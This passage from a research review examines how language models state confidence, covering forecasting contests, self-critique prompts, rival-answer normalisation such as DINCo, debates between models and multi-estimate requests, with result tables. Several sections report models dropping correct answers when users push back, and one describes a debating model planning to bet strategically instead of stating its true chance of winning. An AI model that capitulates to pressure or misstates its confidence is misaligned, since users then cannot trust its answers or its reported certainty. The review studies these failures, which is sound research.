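Live contests, which avoid the problem of an old baseline, also show a near tie. Metaculus regularly pits a team of its best bots against a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

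Much of this progress depends on finding information. The leading systems search for news, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. Progress looks slower when models see only the question, as they did in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions with no other information. On questions that resolved after their training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer and larger ones were not significantly better.

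A forecaster that can search could use a list of missing information to decide what to look up, which is probably a better use of the list than lowering confidence. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, a survey of bot makers from spring 2026, advises them to put more effort into research than into reasoning features, though its evidence is correlational.

### Prompts for newer models

Prompt comparisons on recent models have also found little benefit. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Fable 5, to predict the results of economic studies. One alternative prompt told the model to consider relevant literature, and another told it to consider a mixture of scenarios, which is close to the question about scenario uncertainty. Neither systematically improved accuracy across models. The models predicted effect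 sizes, so the results don't show whether the prompts improved stated confidence.

Metaculus used software to search for better forecasting prompts in two rounds. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in both, which agrees with Schoenegger and colleagues' result. The best prompt for GPT-4.1 produced forecasts closer to the site's human forecasts than the ordinary prompt did. But in a live tournament of about 350 questions, it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

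Forecasters still write this kind of instruction into their prompts. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the prompt instructs a forecasting agent to ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?" and to express doubt through its probabilities, since "Uncertain" is not an accepted answer. This shows what developers think is good practice, but it is not evidence that the question helps.

It is unclear whether the newest forecasters need to be less confident. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes language models as hedging towards 50%, and corrects this with Platt scaling, a recalibration method that here pushes forecasts away from 50%. A common version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this correction to another set of forecasts, the Brier score got slightly worse, from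 0.152 to 0.154.

### Similar instructions outside forecasting

Some experiments outside forecasting use prompts worded much like "consider the unknowns" but measure something else. A prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) tells the model to "identify where your uncertainty originates" before it answers, and lists lack of knowledge and insufficient context as possible sources. The prompt is meant to make the model's words match its internal confidence, which a model could do perfectly while having high confidence in wrong answers.

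*When Confidence Fails* (2026) added phrases to medical questions to suggest that the information was ambiguous or incomplete. It left the clinical facts, answer options and correct answers unchanged, which makes it easier to isolate the phrases' effect on confidence. But because the questions already suggested uncertainty, the model did not have to work out for itself what was missing.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three methods of getting AI agents to report their confidence. Agents were overconfident with all three, though their scores were useful for ranking actions by how likely they were to succeed. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. If so, a model may name more serious gaps when it lists them before settling on an answer. Models using Explicit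 Uncertainty Sources were asked for the list before the forecast, so bad timing doesn't explain that method's weak result.

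## Models asked to criticise their own answers

The Self-Critique forecasting prompt included instructions to answer and review the answer in one reply. It had no significant effect on the Brier score. Other researchers have put the request for a review in a follow-up message.

### "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o that question after three kinds of answer. Hills took the question from research on people, including experiments by Koriat, Lord, Herzog and their colleagues.

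In the first task, Hills gave the model 14 words to assign to either Sara or John, with no other text. The model assigned "home", "children", "wedding" and four similar words to Sara, and all seven words about work to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it answered yes, and explained that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes because the request gave no other basis for choosing.

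The second was a multiple-choice question about a disease of the glianorex, an organ invented for a medical benchmark. The model picked one of the patients described, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options. After the follow-up, it wrote that the disease appeared to be fictional.

For the third, Hills asked the model to describe the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options are less likely to choose anything and less happy with what they choose. The model described a famous experiment with jam but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments, which put the average effect at almost zero. When Hills then asked "could you be wrong?", it brought up failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses.

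Hills got similar results across more than ten runs of each case, and also with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The replies contain useful information. In the glianorex case, the model seems to have overlooked a gap that it could recognise when asked, which Walters and colleagues call a retrievable unknown.

However, Hills tried the question only on three flawed or one-sided first answers, none of which came with a numerical confidence. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of any answer that deserves less than 100% confidence. If a model gives that reply every time, it doesn't help anyone tell wrong answers from right ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

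The reasons the model gives after "yes" could be more informative, but only if they describe more serious problems when the answer is wrong. To test this, a researcher could ask the question after a mixture of right and wrong answers, then check whether a judge who reads only the criticisms can tell which answers were wrong. Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms, but that would probably produce a long list for right answers too.

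### A controlled test of self-critique

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, used questions with known answers and measured both calibration and discrimination. For self-critique, they showed a model the question and its earlier response and told it to consider "potential ambiguities, logical steps, or overlooked aspects", then give a refined answer and a new confidence.

This is fairly close to "consider the unknowns", but the model doesn't have to write down any gaps, and it can change its answer. The prompt also says to give a lower percentage if unsure, as the plain request does.

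These are the results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. ComparisonQA has multiple-choice questions about single facts, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MATH-Perturb has altered maths problems. Each cell gives the figure for the plain request, then for self-critique:

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
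|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ComparisonQA | 69.7 → 68.4 | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 65.1 → 62.9 | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 37.8 → 37.4 | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| DeepSeek, ComparisonQA | 52.4 → 52.3 | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 58.5 → 57.6 | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-Perturb | 65.1 → 65.1 | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

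Calibration got worse in every row, though sometimes only slightly. AUROC never changed by more than 0.02, so self-critique gave these models almost no new information about which answers were wrong.

Some of the rise in ECE came from lower accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence stays the same, each point of lost accuracy adds a point to its ECE. On StrategyQA, Qwen lost 2.2 points of accuracy but its ECE rose by only 1.2, so its confidence probably fell by about a point. On ComparisonQA, its ECE rose by 4.3 points, and lost accuracy explains only 1.3 of them. The other three probably came from higher confidence, which seems to have resulted from looking for overlooked problems.

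The ECE of 0.48 in the last row is odd, because even 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.35 when 65% of the answers are right. Either the model had very low confidence in many right answers, or the scoring misread its output.

Zong and colleagues also repeated the critique for up to five rounds, with four models and six sets of questions. Each prompt included all the earlier responses. On average, calibration and discrimination improved slightly in maths and got worse on factual questions. On all three tests for which they plotted confidence, Llama became less confident over the rounds and Qwen became more confident. The two reasoning models mostly stayed steady.

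Llama's confidence fell and Qwen's rose when they criticised their answers to the same questions, which suggests that the change depended more on each model's general tendencies than on any faults it found. If a researcher had tested only Llama, careful self-criticism might have seemed to explain the fall.

### Critiques written with the answer key

Self-critique did so little that Zong and colleagues tried training models on critiques by a stronger model, GPT-4o. They collected a small model's answers and confidence on 2,000 questions. They then gave GPT-4o the correct answers, had it critique the small model's confidence, and trained the small model to produce those critiques.

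One example question is whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The small model answers no, with 50% confidence. The right answer is yes, so GPT-4o's critique describes the reasoning as weak and suggests lowering the confidence to about 20%.

On StrategyQA, this training lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC from 0.612 to 0.644. Simpler training, which taught the model to state 80% confidence for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, gave about two-thirds of the improvement in ECE (to 0.193) and half of the improvement in AUROC (to 0.629). On ComparisonQA, the critiques made almost no difference.

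The improvement may have little to do with confidence. Qwen's accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.9 points, which would account for most of the 4.7-point fall in its ECE. The same pattern appears elsewhere:

| Model and test | Rise in accuracy (points) | Fall in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, trained on StrategyQA and tested on MATH-Perturb | 4.3 | 3.8 |
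| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 8.3 | 8.5 |

In the three Qwen rows, the simplest explanation is that the model answered more questions correctly but stated about the same confidence as before. The rise in AUROC is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a StrategyQA test of 229 questions, which would give each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.07, more than twice the rise.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that models can criticise themselves well, because GPT-4o had the answer key. Anyone with 2,000 graded answers could also use them for recalibration, but Zong and colleagues did not include that in their comparisons.

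### The same answer as the model's or the user's

Self-criticism may be weak partly because models are biased in favour of their own answers. In a chat, hidden labels mark each piece of text as the user's or the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open-weight models by labelling the same answer as either the user's or the model's and asking how likely it was to be right.

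On a general knowledge test, the models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B, and was 11 points for GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested separately. Presenting the answer as the user's looks like an easy way to improve calibration, since it lowered the six models' average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.608 to 0.429 and their average Brier score from 0.547 to 0.352.

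But the test heavily rewarded lower confidence. The researchers had each model rate all four options on every question, so three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. The four confidences should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the confidences added up to 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for them.

A constant shift would have done almost as well. If a model is overconfident by $o$ on average, taking $\delta$ off every confidence lowers its Brier score by

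$$2\delta o - \delta^2.$$

If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, so that $o$ equals the ECE, subtracting each model's drop in confidence from all its ratings would have lowered the Brier score by about 0.19 on average. The actual improvement was 0.195, which leaves little room for better discrimination, though the researchers don't report AUROC. The models seem to have become less confident in both right and wrong options.

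The model also would not have chosen most of the options, so it is not quite accurate to call them its own. The effect was smaller when the prompt showed a single answer instead of a list of options. The percentages for the model's own answers were 10 points higher on school maths problems and 8 points higher on questions about common misconceptions.

Models also change their answers less often when they can see what they first answered. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to answer again, sometimes with advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first choice and 32.5% when "xx" replaced that choice. It never changed its answer when its first choice was visible and no advice opposed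 it.

Yet opposing advice changed the model's confidence more than the adviser's stated accuracy justified, and more than supporting advice did. This makes a request for criticism hard to word. A model may keep an answer it recognises as its own, but change it if the request sounds like someone else's objection.

### Challenges and threats

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, tested three models that answer questions about pictures and compared them with text-only models from the same families. The plain follow-up to each answer asked the model to say "certain" or "uncertain". The challenge version began "I don't think your answer is right" and told the model to say "certain" only if it still disagreed. Another version threatened to punish the model for saying "certain" about a wrong answer.

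The challenge greatly improved results on the main measure, which counts how often a model calls a right answer "certain" or a wrong one "uncertain". On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 25% to 90% because it called every answer "uncertain" and 90% of its answers were wrong.

The published figures also show how doubt was divided between right and wrong answers. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers that the model called "uncertain", then the percentage of right ones:

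| Model | Plain follow-up | Challenge | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 17 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 17 / 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 / 13 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 99 | 38 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5 (text only) | 40 / 5 | 83 / 44 | 67 / 26 |
| Vicuna-1.5 (text only) | 0 / 0 | 99 / 96 | 25 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE (text only) | 0 / 0 | 87 / 86 | 37 / 9 |

After the challenge, five of the six models expressed doubt about at least 86% of their right answers. With only two possible ratings, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the percentage of wrong answers doubted and the percentage of right answers doubted. Qwen2.5-VL is a clear case of hedging, because its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.53 even though its score on the main measure rose from 33% to 81%.

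The threat had no effect on Qwen2.5-VL and made LLaVA express less doubt. But it did better than hedging with the other four models, which expressed doubt about far more of their wrong answers than their right ones. Vicuna expressed doubt about a quarter of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

The improvement may not have come from the threat. When Ding and colleagues told Vicuna to analyse its answer step by step instead, it expressed doubt about 34% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. With the plain follow-up, Vicuna and DeepSeek-MoE said "certain" every time, so their replies didn't show whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Any instruction that made them say "certain" selectively would have revealed some of that ability. A numerical confidence scale would show whether the threat added information or only changed how sure a model had to be before it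 said "certain".

### When criticism changes the answer

Objections can change the answer as well as the confidence. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models changed 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones after pushback such as "Are you sure?" and appeals to authority. They corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that challenges containing no alternative answer turn right answers into wrong ones without correcting wrong ones.

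Stronger models differ widely in how they respond to challenges. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, put 200 reasoning and maths questions to four leading models, then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned right answers while others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge did not fully explain the difference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models with pushback and with a control that deleted the user's objection. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

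Asking models for self-criticism without pressuring them also had poor early results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer, review the answer for problems and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

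Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). The gains were largest on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% correct and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the gain may come from having a second try, since the study didn't have models answer again without criticising their first answer.

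On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can't easily check its answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had about twice as many wrong answers to begin with.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general rule. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a fraction $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

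$$(1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, revision improves accuracy only if the model corrects its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

Zhang's own tests covered 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on true-or-false trivia, but in only 10 of 28 on school maths. In a separate comparison that held the first answers fixed, all five wordings of the request lowered average accuracy on the trivia. The neutral wording lowered it least. Forceful instructions to switch led to extra changes, more of which were from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

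Models can also correct themselves without a separate request. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them in the same response (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*).

None of these studies of revision shows whether self-criticism improves stated confidence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports token probabilities for cases of outside pressure, in which a prompt pushed a wrong option and the model switched to it. The right answer started at a probability of about 0.90 and the wrong one at 0.06. After the switch, the wrong answer had a probability of about 0.92. Temperature scaling could not restore the right answer in any of the 42 combinations of model and test.

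## Models shown or asked for rival answers

A rival answer gives a model something specific to compare its own answer with, whereas a model that only criticises its own answer has to find the fault itself. Rival answers are closer to what Koriat, Lord and their colleagues asked people to consider. Researchers have listed wrong answers next to the right one, had models rate alternatives they generated, made models debate an opponent, and asked for several guesses in one reply.

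### Wrong answers supplied in a list

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, put factual questions to nine models in two ways. In one version the model answered freely. In the other it chose from four options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Both prompts asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, difficult questions, with free answers before the arrow and the list after it:

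| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 → 73.4 | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80 → 77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4 → 65.4 | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82 → 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 → 47.4 | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83 → 79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7 → 55.8 | 0.760 → 0.239 | 89 → 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 → 44.6 | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85 → 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 → 44.0 | 0.810 → 0.361 | 86 → 80 |
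| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7 → 50.3 | 0.631 → 0.285 | 70 → 79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5 → 45.6 | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85 → 82 |
| QwQ 32B | 7.6 → 51.7 | 0.680 → 0.253 | 76 → 77 |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE. Average confidence can't be higher than that sum, and it equals the sum if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, which is likely with questions this hard. (If the ECE figures leave out questions that a model declined to answer, the free-answer values would be up to about three points higher.)

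The large falls in ECE therefore came almost entirely from higher accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose 39 points, while its confidence probably fell by about four. Llama 4 Scout's confidence seems to have risen.

Choosing from a list is easier than answering without one. If GPT-4o-mini had guessed at random from the list on every question it got wrong without it, its accuracy would have risen by 23 points. The prompt also guaranteed that one option was right, so the list can reveal a mistake even if the model doesn't compare the alternatives. For example, when asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the right answer was Michio Sugeno. If Hinton isn't among the four options, the model can rule out its first answer.

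On TriviaQA, a much easier set, the list slightly worsened the calibration of the two strongest models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, and its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that seeing the options made the model too confident. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 95.6% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 of the 8.3 points of ECE, and underconfidence must account for the other 3.9 or more. More likely, the model's confidence stayed about the same while its accuracy rose above it.

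A fairer test would show the same four options in both conditions and ask for reasons for a rival answer in only one. Koriat and colleagues ran a similar test with people, showing them both options whether or not they had to list reasons. Chhikara's comparison doesn't include such a condition or report AUROC, so it provides little evidence on whether considering alternatives helps a model judge its answers.

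### Rival claims rated one at a time

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models produce the rival answers themselves. Their premise is that a model tends to accept any claim it is shown on a subject it has little information about. Such a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the model accepts claims on this subject too readily.

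The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces several rival answers. If the researchers have access to token probabilities, they search for the answers the model was most likely to give. If not, they ask it for a list.
3. The model rates its own answer and each rival in separate prompts, without seeing the other ratings.
4. A small second model compares the claims. A rival that repeats another rival counts for less, and so does one that doesn't contradict the answer.
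5. A formula divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence in all the claims.

If $p_0$ is the confidence in the answer, $p_i$ the confidence in rival $i$, and $w_i$ the weight from step 4 (between 0 and 1), the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{p_0}{\max\left(1,\; p_0 + \sum_i w_i\,p_i\right)}.$$

Suppose the model answers "1980" with 60% confidence, then gives 60% to 1990, 40% to 1985 and 70% to "the early 1980s". The last claim doesn't contradict 1980, so its weight is zero. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the corrected confidence is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%.

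Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to Paris as the capital of France, 3% to Lyon and 1% to Marseille. These add up to 0.99, and because the formula never divides by less than 1, the confidence in Paris stays at 95%.

The formula makes the correction. The model never reconsiders 1980 in the light of 1990 or lowers its own rating, so the method is very different from telling people to consider the alternative, even though both involve rival answers.

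The full method, called DINCo, averages the corrected confidence with the share of new attempts that agree with the original answer. If two of five new attempts give 1980, the final confidence is the average of 37.5% and 40%, or about 39%.

This table compares four methods. The plain rating is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. For the next column, the model wrote several guesses and a percentage for each in one reply. The first four models answered TriviaQA questions and the last two SimpleQA questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

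| Model | Plain rating | Guesses rated together | Rated separately, then normalised | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
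| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Normalising alone improved both measures for all six models, raising AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can't raise AUROC, so the ratings of rival claims must have added information about which answers were wrong.

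A model's total confidence across competing claims seems to reflect mostly which subjects it doesn't know. In a preliminary test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence over ten competing claims was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Normalising divides the confidence in an answer by this total. If two answers both have 95% confidence, but one has a rival at 90% and the other has no rival above 3%, the first gets a lower normalised score.

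For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability of generating the answer had a slightly higher AUROC (0.800 and 0.773) than DINCo but worse calibration.

The benefit was also smaller when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only numbers that the models wrote out, as an ordinary chatbot user would have to. They took the candidate answers from replies in which models had rated several guesses together, discarded those ratings and asked the models to rate each candidate separately. After normalising, calibration improved for both models, but discrimination improved only for Gemini. GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.213, and its AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.607. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.535 to 0.208, and its AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.595.

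Normalising needed the check for overlapping claims in step 4. Without it, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778, both worse than with the plain rating. The formula wrongly lowers an answer's confidence when it counts the same rival twice or counts a claim compatible with the answer as a rival.

### An opponent in a debate

In a debate, each model sees an opponent argue for a rival position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether US state governors should face recall elections. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win, and the researchers treated the bet as its confidence.

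Only one side can win a debate, so two well-calibrated debaters' confidence of winning should average 50%. In debates between different models, average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended more than 75% confident.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, which removes any real difference in skill, and tried several additions to the prompt:

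| Debate | After opening (%) | After closing (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Copies, told the opponent was highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
| Copies, told to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Copies, told to reason from another perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |

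The instruction to consider losing asked models to think about why they would win, "but also explicitly consider why your opponent could win". It reduced the rise in confidence during the debate from 11.1 points to 3.1, which Prasad and Nguyen present as a marked improvement. Part of that reduction reflects a higher starting point, since models given this instruction started three points more confident than those in ordinary debates between copies. They ended five points less confident, so their final overconfidence was 20 points instead of 25. The rise was also smaller when models were told to reason from another perspective, but they ended slightly more confident than models without that instruction.

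Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% worked much better, although it gave them the right number instead of making them think of it. Even then, average confidence rose between the start and the end, but o3-mini's bets averaged exactly 50% at both points.

The debate format may explain some of the rise. The rebuttal template had a heading "Why We Win", and the closing speech template had headings for the strength of the model's own case and for gaps in the opponent's responses, so the models had to argue in detail that they should win. In the experiments Hirt and Markman describe, explaining a possible outcome made people think it more likely. A debater whose task is to rebut an opponent's arguments may not consider the alternative, even after hearing them.

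The bets are also an imperfect measure of confidence. The winner collected the loser's bet, so a model's best strategy was not to bet its true probability of winning. One model planned to "bet the maximum amount" because it expected the copy it was debating to do the same. But another model judged 86% of the bets in ordinary debates between copies to be consistent with the private reasoning behind them, so strategy probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence.

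Nobody can calculate AUROC for these debates because they have no reliably identified winners. Prasad and Nguyen tried using six AI judges, but the judges were unanimous in only 38% of cases and favoured the side opposing the motion 72% of the time. The smaller rise might mean that models became more cautious when they were losing, or only that the instruction made all of them somewhat more cautious.

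### Several guesses in one reply

A simpler approach is to ask the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Researchers call this a top-k prompt, where k is the number of candidates.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, compared prompts that ask for several guesses (top-k prompts) with other prompts on 2,012 questions about medical images, such as X-rays and MRI scans. Their top-3 prompt asked for three guesses whose probabilities "should sum to 100%", and they took the highest probability as the model's confidence. In results averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only top-k prompts consistently improved calibration. Step-by-step reasoning and a warning that the model would be punished for confident mistakes did not.

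The improvement was small. On open-ended questions, the top-3 prompt reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.356, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.042. Dividing 100% among three guesses may lower the model's confidence in its best guess without giving it any information about whether that guess is correct. Platt scaling, which is fitted to past mistakes, adjusts confidence more accurately.

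Asking for several guesses doesn't always help. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results, rating the guesses together gave a worse ECE than the plain rating for three of the six models, and a worse AUROC for five. Part of the difference may come from using written percentages instead of token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also point out that a model that sees all the candidates at once can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency their method relies on.

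Platt scaling left the AUROC of the medical models unchanged. To improve it, Byun and colleagues added a second measurement. They sampled a model's answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy, and used these to calculate a score $h$ for how likely an answer was to have no basis in the image. They then combined it with the stated confidence $c$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c + b h + d)}}$$

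The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ come from graded answers, and a few dozen were enough to get much of the benefit. AUROC rose by an average of 0.053 across eight models, with larger gains on the questions without fixed answers. As with DINCo, the model supplied an extra measurement and a formula corrected its confidence.

### Several estimates with weights

Models can also give several estimates of a single probability, each weighted by its plausibility. In an example from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

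Five estimates and a single one came to almost the same number here, but across many questions they often didn't. Jhang preregistered an experiment with four models, using problems that have a known right answer. Some required combining a base rate with new evidence. Others required averaging the success rates of two groups, with the same facts worded once as successes and once as failures. These are the average errors in percentage points:

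| Request | Base-rate problems | Two-group problems | Difference between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the two kinds of error by 2.8 and 2.1 points, and the difference between wordings by 3.9 points, compared with asking for several estimates without weights. Each figure changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang took a plain average of the same estimates instead of using the weights. The increases therefore came from the request itself, which apparently led the models to produce worse estimates.

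Asking for several estimates with weights, instead of one estimate, doubled the error on base-rate problems. It reduced the error on two-group problems, but mainly because of one model, Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points.

The effect of asking for several estimates also differs among models. In an earlier experiment, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for weighted estimates raised gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

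Jhang also tested normalisation directly, on problems with three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The average error was 8.67 points when models had to make the three probabilities add up to 100%. It was 7.40 when models gave all three in one reply without that constraint and a formula rescaled them, a small but significant improvement. Asking about each option in a separate prompt before rescaling gave an error of 6.96, not significantly better than 7.40.

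This last result seems to conflict with Wang and Stengel-Eskin's case for separate prompts, but there was little inconsistency to correct, since the separately stated probabilities already added up to 100.3% on average. On trivia about unfamiliar people, the total can be far higher. In addition, Jhang's problems measure how well a model estimates a probability, not whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

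### Why unknowns are harder to use

Normalising works because rival answers exclude each other, so confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. Unknowns, however, can exist together. Someone comparing the fuel economy of two cars may not know their engine sizes, their weights or the year of the test. A researcher therefore can't use a total across unknowns to tell whether the model has been too confident, or by how much.

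In the formula for unknown evidence given earlier, confidence depends on a weight $w$ that shrinks as a person notices more gaps. The list of gaps doesn't determine that weight, so the model has to choose it, a step that DINCo avoids. Asking the model to score each gap may not help, since Jhang's results suggest that asking for weights can make estimates worse. Duplicates would also be a problem, as they were among the rival claims, because a model could list both engine size and engine power and count almost the same gap twice.

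Some unknowns can be turned into cases that exclude each other. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are all the possible values of the missing fact, then

$$P(\text{answer is right}) = \sum_k P(u_k)\,P(\text{answer is right} \mid u_k).$$

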